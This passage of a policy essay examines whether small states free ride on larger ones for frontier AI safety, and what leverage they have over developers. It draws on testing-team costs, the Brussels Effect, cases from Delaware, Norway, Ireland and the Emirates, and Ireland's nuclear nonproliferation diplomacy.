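| Lack of capacity | Money, borrowed staff or a shared team | The state does cheap tasks, skips expensive ones and accepts help |
| Dependence on a larger ally | The ally changes its position | The state follows its ally even when acting would cost nothing |
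| Low political attention | An incident, a campaign or an interested minister | No minister has ever had to decide |

Spending figures alone will rarely show why a small state leaves the work to larger ones, partly because economists disagree about what counts as free riding. Kuokstyte describes two definitions in *Transatlantic security as a political economic challenge*. A free rider may be an ally that falls short of an agreed target, or one that tends to cut its spending when others raise theirs. Only the first would also include a state that lacks capacity, because a state with no qualified staff falls short whatever its allies do.

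The second definition is more informative but can miss milder cases. One study that Plümper and Neumayer review found that the smaller NATO allies raised their spending when the United States did, but by less, so they were still leaving part of the work to the Americans. For AI, the most useful test would be how small states respond if a large state cuts its testing programme. A free rider with staff to spare should do more. A dependent state might do less, to stay in line with its ally, and a state without capacity or interest would carry on as before.

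A government can sign a joint statement at almost no cost and without hiring engineers, so the wish to save money doesn't explain a refusal well. Nor does lack of capacity, except that a very small foreign ministry may not have had time to read the statement. Dependence and low attention are better explanations, although a government may also just think the statement is a bad one. New Zealand's decision to stay out of the September 2026 call, for example, is therefore weak evidence of whether it would pay for testing.

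Olson and Zeckhauser noted that an ally may give way on policy in return for a partner's taking on more of the cost. A small state that relies on American protection and keeps quiet about American AI policy could be making this trade. It would look like a free rider in the budget figures because they don't record policy concessions.

The easiest explanation to overlook is that a small state has paid little attention to AI safety. This differs from free riding, which requires someone to have weighed the costs and benefits. If a state begins to act soon after a scandal at home, while other countries are doing nothing new, its earlier inaction was probably due to inattention. Australia's taskforce on AI incidents, which began work after the Medicare breach, fits this pattern, but Australia is a middle power and a single case is weak evidence.

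### What a testing team costs

The argument that small states lack capacity starts with fixed costs. A frontier model needs the same tests whether the government asking for them represents 400,000 people or 80 million. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year, or about 95p per resident. Australia's institute has roughly £4 million, or about 15p per resident. If Australia matched British spending per person, it would spend about £27 million.

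Size therefore explains only part of the gap between the two. The rest is equally consistent with the Atlantis theory, in which the smaller partner contributes less than its share, and with low political attention. Australia's institute is also new.

A small state can be useful without matching Britain. Suppose, for illustration, that fifteen specialists cost £150,000 each a year with overheads, and that computing and secure premises bring the annual total to £4 million. That would be about 75p per person in New Zealand, which is less than Britain spends per head, but nearly £3 in Estonia and £10 in Iceland.

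Even £3 per person is little compared with Estonia's defence spending, which ERR News reports was €769 per person in 2025. The team would cost less than half a percent of that. When a state of a few million people says it cannot afford a small testing team, it usually means it would rather spend the money on something else, which may be reasonable. Iceland could more plausibly say it is too small. The eight Nordic and Baltic countries together have about 34 million people and could run the same team for about 12p per person.

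Finding the fifteen people may be harder than paying them. *Navigating AI Governance*, by Curtis and Head, uses Australia to describe how AI's complexity leaves policymakers knowing much less than developers, and how the technology spreads faster than democratic institutions can respond. A country with a fifth of Australia's population has fewer specialists to recruit, so the problem should be worse there.

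The broadest evidence on capacity comes from the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. A group of researchers in Beijing wrote it, with a co-leader from the University of Cambridge. For each country, they looked for public evidence up to 31 August 2026 on 22 indicators and judged whether the country had "relatively stable arrangements". They published no overall scores or rankings.

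Sixteen of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for setting standards, and fourteen for taking part in international bodies. Fewer than 40 percent had them for adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The World Internet Conference links the uneven progress in testing and research to their need for specialist teams, tools built up over time and steady investment. This supports the argument from capacity. But thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income, and only six had stable arrangements for reporting incidents, which costs much less than testing. If money and staff were the main obstacle, reporting should be more common than testing.

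The comparison is rough, because each indicator has its own criteria and the researchers may have missed arrangements that governments do not publicise. It also provides little evidence about small states in particular, because the only ones in the sample are Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, which are all wealthy and have invested heavily in AI. Norway, Finland, Estonia and New Zealand are not included. Still, if most countries in a group that includes Germany and Japan have no settled way to report AI incidents, a small state's lack of one is weak evidence that it is too small to have one.

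### When relying on larger states goes wrong

A small state has a selfish reason to stop free riding only because free riding can fail. The large state may not provide the good, may provide a version that suits itself, or may reserve some of the benefits for those who contribute.

The large state may decide that safety requires giving up too much. For the United States or China, restricting frontier models could mean giving up a lead to the other. In the earlier example, a unit of safety was worth 10 to the large state and cost 5. If buying it also means losing 5.5 in competition with a rival, the full cost is 10.5 and the large state will not buy it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

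That may worry a small state without always giving it a reason to spend. Its contribution of up to 1 can make the difference when a unit costs 10.5, but not when it costs 20. Small states can achieve more if they decide together. Six that each value a unit at 1 would jointly buy one that costs 5, even if the large state did nothing. Olson and Zeckhauser suggested a union among NATO's smaller members for a similar reason. Joint decisions could work for testing or research, which small states can pay for themselves, but not for limits on what American or Chinese companies may build, which only the United States and China can readily impose.

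A large state may also provide safety in a form that suits itself. NATO's members disagreed about how much to spend on nuclear weapons and how much on conventional forces, and the allies who paid most had the strongest claim to decide. An American or Chinese testing programme would naturally concentrate on threats to American or Chinese systems. If it checked a model's safeguards mainly in English or Chinese, nobody would know how well they worked in Estonian or Icelandic. A small state that wants checks in its own language may have to run them itself. These checks mainly benefit its own residents, so it is much less tempted than usual to wait for others to act.

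Finally, contributors can keep some benefits to themselves. Everyone gains when a developer fixes a flaw, but confidential test results, warnings before the fix and early access to American models can go to only a few. The prospect of being left out changes behaviour. Elias studied 144 requests that the United States made to its local allies in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. Those allies did some free riding on about 45 percent of the requests, depending on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefits. Norway and Singapore are not fighting for survival with American help, as those governments were, but the incentive is similar. A small state that wants confidential warnings may need to offer something in return, such as a competent team or its own test results.

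Larger states that want more help from small ones could agree with them in advance to share costs by a fixed formula, such as splitting every bill in proportion to what each state gains. In the example where a unit costs 10.5, the large state would pay about 9.55 for a benefit of 10 and the small one about 0.95 for a benefit of 1, so both would want to buy.

NATO members paid for shared pipelines and supply depots according to negotiated percentages, and small members contributed proportionately more than large ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. In 1960 Norway spent about half as large a share of its national income on its armed forces as the United States did, but its share of the infrastructure bill was seven times as large relative to its income. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that, besides the negotiated formula, the facilities were all in continental Europe, brought foreign money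 into the host countries and cost little compared with an army, so small members could gain prestige cheaply. A jointly funded AI testing centre in a small state would offer its host some of the same advantages.

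## Can a small jurisdiction make frontier developers change anything?

The United States can order an American developer to change a model because the company, its managers and most of its computers are inside the country. A small jurisdiction rarely has any of these. It can set conditions for selling in its market, but that market is small. A few small jurisdictions also have leverage over a particular company, for example because it is registered there or relies on local electricity.

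### How one market's rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the spread of European Union rules beyond Europe. The EU has about 450 million fairly rich consumers, so most large companies meet its rules rather than lose those customers. If keeping a second, laxer version of a product for other markets costs more than it saves, the company sells the European version everywhere. As *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) summarises the theory, firms often adopt European rules even where those rules have no legal force. Other governments may later copy the rules into their own law.

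The effect therefore requires a market too valuable to leave and a product that is expensive to make in two versions. Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, met both conditions. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, certainly meets the first. GGI, a network of professional firms, notes that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, or up to $1.5 billion for a developer with annual sales of $50 billion.

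Governments have been slow to copy the AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, while Peru had passed two laws modelled on the European approach but had little capacity to enforce them. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the hope that the Act will set a global standard with a more modest view, in which it is one approach among several and regulators learn from one another. Even if few governments copy the Act, companies might still change their models in response to it, and for frontier safety the companies matter more.

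### Why a small market is easier to leave

A frontier developer deciding whether to stay in a country compares what it earns there with what the country's rules cost. Suppose it makes a profit of $10 a year per resident wherever it operates. Suppose also that a government requires safety tests that cost $20 million a year, regardless of how many customers the country has.

| Market | Yearly profit | Share the tests would take |
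|---|---|---|
| European Union (450 million people) | $4.5 billion | 0.4 percent |
| New Zealand (5 million) | $50 million | 40 percent |
| Estonia alone (1.4 million) | $14 million | More than all of it |
| Iceland (400,000) | $4 million | Five times as much |

The developer would barely notice the European rule, complain loudly about New Zealand's, and leave Estonia or Iceland. Market size matters much less for a rule whose cost rises with the number of customers. If handling complaints cost $1 per resident, it would take a tenth of the profit in every market, so Iceland could demand it as easily as Germany could.

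A small state can also ask for something that a larger market already requires. Once a developer has run tests for the EU, sending the results to New Zealand's government takes almost no extra work. This gives the small state information but does not change how developers build their models.

Companies also think about precedent. Even if complying with a New Zealand rule would cost a developer slightly less than the New Zealand market is worth, it might still leave to discourage Australia and Canada from passing the same rule. It would lose little revenue by leaving such a small market.

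Google made such a threat in New Zealand. In 2024 the government took up the Fair Digital News Bargaining Bill, which would have made large platforms negotiate payments to news publishers. On 4 October Google's country director, Caroline Rainsford, wrote that if the bill became law in its existing form, Google would stop linking to New Zealand news in its search engine and other services and would end its commercial agreements with local publishers. Google did not threaten to leave the country. The government later put the bill on hold while it waited to see what Australia would do. Google's threat may have contributed to the delay, but it is not clear that it was decisive, because ACT, one of the governing parties, already opposed the bill.

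Google had made a bigger threat in Australia, which has about five times as many people. In January 2021 it said it might withdraw its search engine. Parliament passed a softened law the next month, and Google stayed and signed deals with publishers. But population does not explain everything. Canada has more people than Australia, yet Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there since August 2023 rather than pay for it. Meta gave up little of value by removing news.

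OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023, after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It restored the service four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. Italy has 59 million people and belongs to the EU, where other regulators were watching. A country of two million outside the EU could not safely expect the same result.

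### Can compliance stop at the border?

When a developer meets one market's rules, people elsewhere benefit only if it also changes the product they use. Two recent essays disagree about whether this happens with AI, and Schwab and colleagues discuss both in their mapping of twenty jurisdictions.

Christoph (2026) argues that companies can vary AI compliance by market more easily than they could vary privacy compliance. To meet the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that stored and processed data, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system running for everyone else. An AI developer can keep the same model and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and disclosures and everyone else the minimum. Most of the expense is in building the model, so maintaining two sets of documents costs little. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where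 rules may eventually require changes to the model itself, but those rules can shape what developers do only if the EU spells out its requirements early enough.

Iradukunda (2025) replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models apply to the model throughout, rather than to the products around it. Customising a model for each market is expensive, so the Code becomes a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it. Anton Leicht, a critic of attempts to govern American AI from abroad, similarly argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that developers cannot feasibly build wholly separate AI products for a vital market, so that market's conditions of entry work as rules on development.

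The answer probably depends on the measure. If European testing reveals that a model will help somebody make a pathogen, and the developer retrains the model to refuse, the developer has no obvious reason to sell the dangerous version in Asia. But it can easily give a risk report only to regulators in Brussels. Filters fall between these cases, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can check requests with separate software and set that software differently for each country. Iradukunda's argument is therefore weaker for such filters. A developer can also delay a release in Europe while selling the unchanged model elsewhere.

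The timing slightly favours Christoph. The law firm Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (September 2026) reports that many of the issues that matter most to providers are still unclear. If developers have to guess what the EU requires, they will design their models first and fit the documents to the rules afterwards.

If a small state acting alone requires only documents, a developer will accept the rule because compliance is cheap, but people abroad gain little from it. A rule that forces a change to the model would protect people everywhere, but it also makes a small market not worth serving.

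### What twenty jurisdictions have written

If small states could easily regulate developers through market access, some would probably have done it by now. The mapping by Schwab and colleagues allows a partial check. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the official texts of the EU and nineteen countries and territories for rules in four areas: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. When a complete search turned up nothing, the team recorded the absence as a finding.

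The search produced 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidelines and strategies. Only 85 of them (22 percent) were in binding law, and the EU and Brazil had more than half of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own. Just six of the 136 provisions on evaluation were binding, and most of the 136 called for an organisation to check its own model or system.

The paper says that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but in its detailed findings it treats Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act as also applying to the company that built the model. South Korea is a middle power, so either way no small state in the sample had imposed such a duty on its own.

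Four of the twenty are small states or close to it. Singapore and Switzerland have fewer than ten million people, Israel has about ten million, and the United Arab Emirates has about eleven million.

| Jurisdiction | What the researchers found | Areas with no provision | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 13 instruments, 27 provisions | None | Three instruments, two of them limited to one sector |
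| Switzerland | One instrument | Risk assessment, evaluation, incident reporting | None |
| Israel | 3 instruments, 8 provisions | Risk assessment | None |
| United Arab Emirates | 32 provisions | Incident reporting | Two provisions, both in a Dubai financial free zone |

Singapore has the broadest coverage, mainly through published voluntary tests. Its guidance on generative AI recommends that companies report incidents above a certain severity but does not define that threshold. Israel has fewer than a third as many provisions, but one of them uses a reporting system that already works. Its anti-money-laundering authority tells banks and similar bodies to file a report when they suspect that someone has used generative AI or a deepfake for fraud. That duty falls on the bank, and the model's developer is not told about the report.

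The Emirates has written more about loss of control than any other jurisdiction in the sample. Its advisory ethics guidelines state, for example, that AI systems should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. In a more practical document, the central bank expects banks to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. This is formally guidance, but an expert who reviewed the Emirati findings said that a bank that ignored it would risk losing its licence.

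A small state that cannot license a developer such as OpenAI could still influence it through the banks it does license, all of which can insist on the same terms from their suppliers. Japan does something similar with government purchases by requiring tests before a ministry starts using a system and again after a major update. A developer can refuse to sell to these customers, so the method works only while meeting the terms costs less than the contracts are worth. It also gives a government no say over models that its banks and ministries don't buy.

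The mapping shows that several rich and well-organised small states have so far written rules mostly for companies they already supervise. It cannot prove that a small state's rule would fail, because it records what the texts require but not whether anyone obeys them. It also leaves out defence and national security, where some governments may have stricter, unpublished arrangements, and the researchers, who chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, warn against generalising from them.

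### Borrowing the European Union's weight

An expert who reviewed the Swiss findings said Switzerland has only one instrument because it relies on the reach of the EU's AI Act. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains that the Act covers providers outside the EU if the results of their systems affect people inside it. A developer that changes its model to comply with the Act will probably sell the same model in Switzerland. Switzerland gets this protection without voting on the rules, paying for enforcement or antagonizing the US government.

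Estonia has more leverage over developers through the EU than it would alone. The EU AI Act applies directly in every member state, and people can rely on it in their national courts. In the earlier example, a testing requirement costing $20 million would have driven the developer out of Estonia. If the EU imposed the same requirement, the developer would risk losing 450 million customers by refusing to comply.

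Small members also help to write the EU's rules, though larger states may rewrite what they draft. Estonia has about 0.3 percent of the EU's population but about 1 percent of the seats in the European Parliament (7 of 720). In the Council, where governments vote, most laws need the support of at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65 percent of the population. Malta's vote counts as much as Germany's towards the 15. The Council's chair rotates every six months, and the country holding it drafts compromises. Slovenia, with two million people, held the chair in late 2021 and produced the first text of the AI Act to deal with general-purpose AI. Its draft would have largely exempted such systems, but France, which chaired next, moved the text towards regulating them.

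Norway and Iceland are outside the EU but usually adopt its single-market laws through the European Economic Area, without a vote on them.

A state outside the EU can still pass on evidence. Iradukunda proposes that these governments keep databases of serious AI incidents, use the same categories of harm as the Code of Practice, and share the databases with the EU's AI Office. The AI Office can demand information from a developer, test its model, and require the developer to fix the model or withdraw it from the European market. A report from New Zealand could therefore lead the AI Office to order a correction that New Zealand could not order itself. Iradukunda also warns that the better-resourced partner will set the agenda, so a problem that affects only Māori speakers, for example, might not be addressed for a long time.

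All of this depends on whether the EU is willing to enforce the Act. Leicht doubts that the EU will apply the Act to American developers once it becomes burdensome, because those developers can call on the US government for help. The Code of Practice also binds only those who sign it, and Meta refused to sign in July 2025.

Companies may also threaten to leave Europe. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 16 percent of AI start-ups said they were considering stopping AI development or moving abroad because of the planned Act. A start-up can consider moving without doing so, and one that moved would still be subject to the Act if it kept its European customers. The survey is even weaker evidence about frontier developers, most of which are already outside the EU.

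### Delaware and OpenAI's restructuring

Delaware, which has about a million people, is the clearest case of a small jurisdiction obtaining safety commitments from a frontier developer. Its power over OpenAI came from charity law rather than its market.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity registered in Delaware, and later set up a business under the charity's control to raise money. By 2025 it wanted to turn that business into a more conventional company whose shares investors could own. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has a duty to protect the assets of Delaware charities and could have gone to court to block the change. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, would make part of a very large investment only if the change was finished by the end of the year.

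Jennings announced on 28 October 2025 that she would not object, subject to several conditions. The charity would keep the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors. On safety and security, those directors would have to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the charity's board could halt the release of a model, even one that met the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair could attend the company's board meetings but could not be one of its directors.

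These are stronger terms than any small country has obtained from a frontier developer by regulating its market. It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to Delaware, because California's attorney general negotiated at the same time, and California has 39 million people and OpenAI's headquarters. The safety committee also existed before the deal. But OpenAI had planned to end the charity's control of the business, and it dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with both attorneys general. The conditions also depend on people inside OpenAI, since the committee has to be willing to stop a release against the wishes of colleagues who have spent months on the model.

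Using this power could have cost Delaware a lot of revenue. Roughly a quarter of the state's revenue comes from fees and taxes on companies registered there, and they can register elsewhere. Tesla moved its registration to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package. A charity cannot leave as easily with assets that the attorney general protects, which partly explains why Jennings was able to be firm.

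Few small states could repeat this. Anthropic is also registered in Delaware, but it is not a charity, so the attorney general has much less power over it. No frontier developer has its legal home in Estonia or New Zealand. The opportunity also came when OpenAI needed approval by a deadline. A small state that registers, licenses or subsidises an AI company may get a similar opportunity, and it will bargain better if it has decided on its safety conditions beforehand.

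### Norway's shares

Norway's leverage comes from owning shares. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil and gas revenue, was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025 and owns on average around 1.5 percent of the world's listed companies. It is a large shareholder in Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Because it invests mainly in listed shares, it generally cannot buy into a developer such as OpenAI while the company is private.

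Norway's fund has put mild pressure on companies over AI. In August 2023 it published its expectations, including that boards take responsibility for AI and that companies be open about how their systems work and manage the risks properly. It can raise these points with companies and vote at shareholders' meetings. But the founders of Alphabet and Meta own special shares that give them a majority of the votes, so the fund could not outvote them even if most other investors agreed with it.

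The fund could also threaten to sell its shares, but a sale would not change any model. Somebody else would buy the shares, though the price might fall for a while. A sale works mainly as a public accusation, which can provoke objections from other governments. In 2025 the fund sold its shares in the American manufacturer Caterpillar over the use of its bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank, and the US State Department said it was "very troubled". That November, Norway's parliament suspended the ethical rules that led to such sales while it had them reviewed. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared that the rules could force the fund to sell its shares in the largest technology companies, which are among its biggest investments.

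So a state with $2 trillion found this leverage too expensive to use over a war that many of its voters cared about. It seems unlikely to use it over model testing, which would probably attract less public support. The state can still meet with companies and vote its shares at little expense, and a large, patient shareholder may persuade a board to do something it was already considering.

### Ireland's regulators

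Ireland, with about 5.5 million people, hosts the European headquarters of Google, Meta, X, OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base leads supervision of that company across the EU. The Irish Data Protection Commission therefore has authority over the data of several hundred million people, and it has used that authority to change how developers train their models.

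In June 2024 Meta postponed a plan to train its AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked it to. Two months later the commission took X to Ireland's High Court over the use of European posts to train Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's xAI. X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected between May and August, and in September made the promise permanent. Meta started training on European posts in May 2025, after making it easier for users to object.

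The commission was protecting privacy, and neither case made a model less able to help with a cyberattack. But both show that an official body in a small country can halt a large developer's activity within weeks if the law it enforces covers a big enough market. Ireland could not do the same for frontier safety, because under the AI Act only the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. The Irish government would have to persuade it to act.

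A small jurisdiction might hesitate to try. A handful of American companies pay a large share of Ireland's corporation tax, and Irish governments have worked hard to keep them. When the European Commission ordered Apple to pay Ireland €13 billion in back taxes in 2016, Ireland joined Apple in contesting the order in court for eight years, and lost. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is independent of ministers, which makes it easier for the country to act against a company that its government wants to keep. A small state designing an AI regulator could make it independent in the same way.

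### Computing capacity in the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has cheap energy and the money to turn it into computing capacity, which frontier developers badly need. In May 2025 the Emirati and American governments announced a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power. G42, an Emirati company, agreed to build the first one-gigawatt section for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

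In theory, hosting a data centre gives a small state strong leverage over a developer that depends on it. The data centre cannot move, so the state could demand safety tests before letting the developer train or run a new model there. But the state depends on the developer's home country for its chips. The United States licenses exports of the most advanced chips and could refuse to license the next shipment.

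So far, the United Arab Emirates has mostly accepted conditions rather than set them. G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems under American pressure before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The security terms announced with the Abu Dhabi campus were meant to keep American chips out of Chinese hands. According to Schwab and colleagues, Emirati law imposed no binding evaluation requirement on model developers as of 30 July 2026.

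The Emirates would risk tens of billions of dollars of investment, and its ambition to become a centre of AI, if it used its leverage over developers. A developer that disliked the terms could train its models elsewhere and use Abu Dhabi only to serve customers. The terms would be more effective if other hosts, such as Saudi Arabia, asked for the same ones, because the developer would have fewer places to go.

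### A coalition to halt superintelligence

States that each have little or moderate leverage might together have a lot. Conjecture, an AI company in London, and ControlAI, a campaign group, have proposed in a paper that a coalition of middle powers press the United States and China to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. A small state could join too. Leicht reports that the plan includes threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure, even that of a former ally. He calls the paper "admirably honest" about what it would take to affect American development from outside, and thinks it shows why the attempt is hopeless.

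His main objection is that each member would gain by leaving. Suppose, for example, that twenty states join and each values a halt at 100. Keeping up the pressure costs each member 2 in lost trade, and the United States offers 3 to any member that leaves. The coalition has a 40 percent chance of success if all twenty stay, and each departure lowers that chance by 2 percentage points.

If all the members stay, each has an expected gain of 40 and pays only 2. But a single member that leaves loses just 2 in expected gain (2 percent of 100), saves the 2 it would have paid, and collects 3 from the American offer, so it comes out 3 ahead. Every other member has the same incentive. If they all leave, they lose a chance of success worth far more to them than the American offer.

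The members could try to prevent this by agreeing that the whole coalition dissolves if anyone leaves. A defector would then lose 40, much more than it gains by leaving. But nobody would believe the threat, because after one departure the other nineteen would still have a 38 percent chance of success and every reason to continue. They could punish the defector with tariffs instead, but it would have to lose more than 3 from them, and the United States could raise its offer.

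The calculation changes for governments that think superintelligence would probably kill everyone. If a halt is worth 1,000 to each member instead of 100, a member that leaves gives up 20 to gain 5, so members have reason to stay. The proposal therefore makes most sense for states that already agree about the danger, but Leicht points out that the potential members are politically very different. A change of government could lead one of them to defect within months.

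Some members would also matter more than others. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips, so a Dutch departure would lower the chance of success by far more than 2 points. The United States would also offer the Netherlands more to leave. Estonia's departure would hardly change the odds, but Estonia relies on American protection against Russia and could lose it by staying. Leicht adds that the strategy has no "off-ramps". If the coalition threatened sabotage and Washington ignored the threat, the members would have to back down in public or attack the infrastructure of a country that some of them depend on for defence.

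## Do large states follow when small ones lead?

The leadership argument rests on the hope that a small state can persuade a developer or a large government to change, even if it cannot force one to. The argument holds in a particular case only if the developer or government does something it would not otherwise have done. Acting first is not enough, because a large state may later do the same thing for its own reasons.

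### Four ways to lead

A government can lead by revealing what it privately knows. Suppose it has found that safety tests cost much less than companies claim. Other governments may doubt this, because the first government would gain from their testing even if the claim were false. *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (Hermalin, 1998) studies this problem inside organisations, where a leader may have a reason to mislead the people she wants to follow her. She can convince them by visibly working hard first, because the effort would not be worth her while if she knew the project was poor. A government can do something similar by paying for the tests before it asks others to.

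A government can also try out a policy when nobody knows whether it will work. If it does, governments in similar circumstances can copy it at less risk. A small country could show that an office for AI incident reports runs well with five staff, and Germany could then set up the same office. Showing that strict duties on developers work would be harder, because a developer might leave a small market over rules it would accept in a large one.

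Leadership may instead change what governments consider acceptable. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe how norms, or shared standards of proper behaviour, spread between states. Committed campaigners first persuade a few governments. Once enough have joined, others imitate them to fit in, look legitimate or think well of themselves. Eventually hardly anyone questions the norm. This imitation rarely starts before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. It also matters which states adopt it, because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without certain "critical" states.

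Women's right to vote is an encouraging example for small states. New Zealand, Australia and Finland granted it first, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later. By 1930 twenty states had granted it, about a third of the total, and some 48 more did in the next twenty years. But until 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, so New Zealand's example probably did not persuade London or Washington by itself. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has a theory of why norms reach a tipping point or can predict when one will. A campaign backed by fifty governments therefore cannot know whether it is about to spread or stall, as many do.

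In *Norm Entrepreneurs*, Ingebritsen (2002) describes the Nordic countries as militarily weak states that deliberately promote new norms on the environment, peacemaking and foreign aid, and calls their influence "social power". On aid, at least, that influence has had limits. The United States has never met the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income, which Norway, Sweden and Denmark have met in most years since the 1970s.

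Finally, a small state can draft an agreement or host the talks. This takes diplomatic skill more than good conduct. Two rivals may each reject a text the other wrote but accept much the same text from Ireland, as long as both want some kind of agreement.

### How a good example can backfire

Setting an example can also make others do less. *Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991) examines what happens when one of two countries cuts pollution by more than its own interests justify. *Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003) sets out the reasoning, which resembles that of Big and Little Atlantis. Cutting each further tonne costs more and brings less benefit, so when one country does more, the other country's last few tonnes are no longer worth cutting.

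An invented example shows the size of the effect. Let q₁ and q₂ be the tonnes that two identical countries cut, and let the net benefit to country 1 be

30(q₁ + q₂) − ½(q₁ + q₂)² − ½q₁²

with the same formula for country 2, except that the last term is ½q₂². Country 1 does best by cutting (30 − q₂)/2, and country 2 by cutting (30 − q₁)/2, so left to themselves they cut 10 each. If country 1 sets an example by cutting 14, country 2 responds by cutting only 8. The total rises from 20 to 22, half as much as country 1 intended. Country 1's net benefit falls from 350 to 320, while country 2's rises from 350 to 386.

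Setting an example can also hurt country 1 in later negotiations. If neither had acted early, the two could have agreed to cut 12 each, which is worth 360 to each. But once country 1 has committed to 14, country 2 gets 386 without any agreement, so it will refuse the equal deal. They can still settle on a total of about 24, with country 1 cutting nearly 15 and country 2 a little over 9. Hoel found that when the first country's costs rise much faster than the second's, shifting cuts onto the first can leave the final total lower than if it had never set an example. He concluded that environmental groups might be unwise to press their own governments to act alone.

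The result assumes that each country knows the costs, responds only to its own interests, and learns nothing from the other's action. Zagonari (1998), in *International Pollution Problems*, describes the framework as static. Brandt shows that when costs are uncertain but similar in both countries, a country that has privately found that cutting pollution is cheap can reveal this by making a large cut, and the other may then cut more as well. The large cut also weakens industry lobbyists in the other country, whose main argument is the expense. If the two countries' costs were unrelated, learning that one could cut cheaply would only encourage the other to leave the work to it.

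Even so, Brandt expects the country that moves first to be disappointed. Suppose five governments put the chance that others will follow them at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 percent. The one that guessed 10 percent is the most likely to act, although the average guess is 4 percent. Brandt compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the object's value.

Hoel's result is less of a concern for small states on frontier AI than for polluting countries. Small states have almost no models to hold back, so their restraint cannot make American restraint less worthwhile. The effect could arise with testing, if a large state cut its own programme because Norway was already finding the flaws. Brandt's warning about overoptimism, however, applies fully to small states.

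### Ireland and the spread of nuclear weapons

In 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's minister for external affairs, began a campaign at the United Nations to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Ireland had fewer than three million people, no nuclear weapons and no nuclear industry. According to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, critics at home objected that "a tiny country" had no right to an opinion on matters better left to the great powers, and that Aiken would make enemies in the United States.

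Aiken proposed a bargain in which the nuclear powers would not supply nuclear weapons to other states, and those states would not make them. He met so much opposition that he withdrew his draft and asked a committee of the General Assembly to vote on one modest paragraph, which acknowledged that more nuclear states would endanger peace. The committee passed it on 31 October 1958 by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions. The Soviet bloc voted for it and Western-aligned countries abstained.

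The United States objected because it wanted to share nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. American officials called the Irish idea "potentially dangerous", according to the Irish Independent's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. But Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, saw that it had "great appeal" and would be hard to oppose in public (O'Driscoll, 2025). The General Assembly passed Irish resolutions in 1959 and 1960. In November 1960 the US Department of State was still telling its diplomats in Paris to warn NATO governments about how the resolution might affect the alliance's plans.

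The American position changed after John F. Kennedy became president in 1961. Irish diplomats also worded that year's resolution to avoid the question of sharing nuclear weapons within alliances. The General Assembly adopted it unanimously on 4 December, as a member of the Irish delegation recalls in The Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament*. The United States and the Soviet Union then led the detailed negotiations, and Ireland deliberately stayed out of them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

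The superpowers would probably have made some kind of nonproliferation treaty without Ireland. Francis Gavin writes in *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) that they colluded to stop the spread of nuclear weapons because neither wanted other states, including friends, to have them. Hunt (2022), in *The Nuclear Club*, finds that American and Soviet leaders shared a compelling interest in stopping the spread. But *Into the bargain*, Hunt's earlier dissertation, disputes accounts that explain the treaty by superpower dominance or by the thaw between Washington and Moscow. A shared interest does not produce a treaty text by itself, and in 1958 the two governments were on opposite sides of Aiken's vote.

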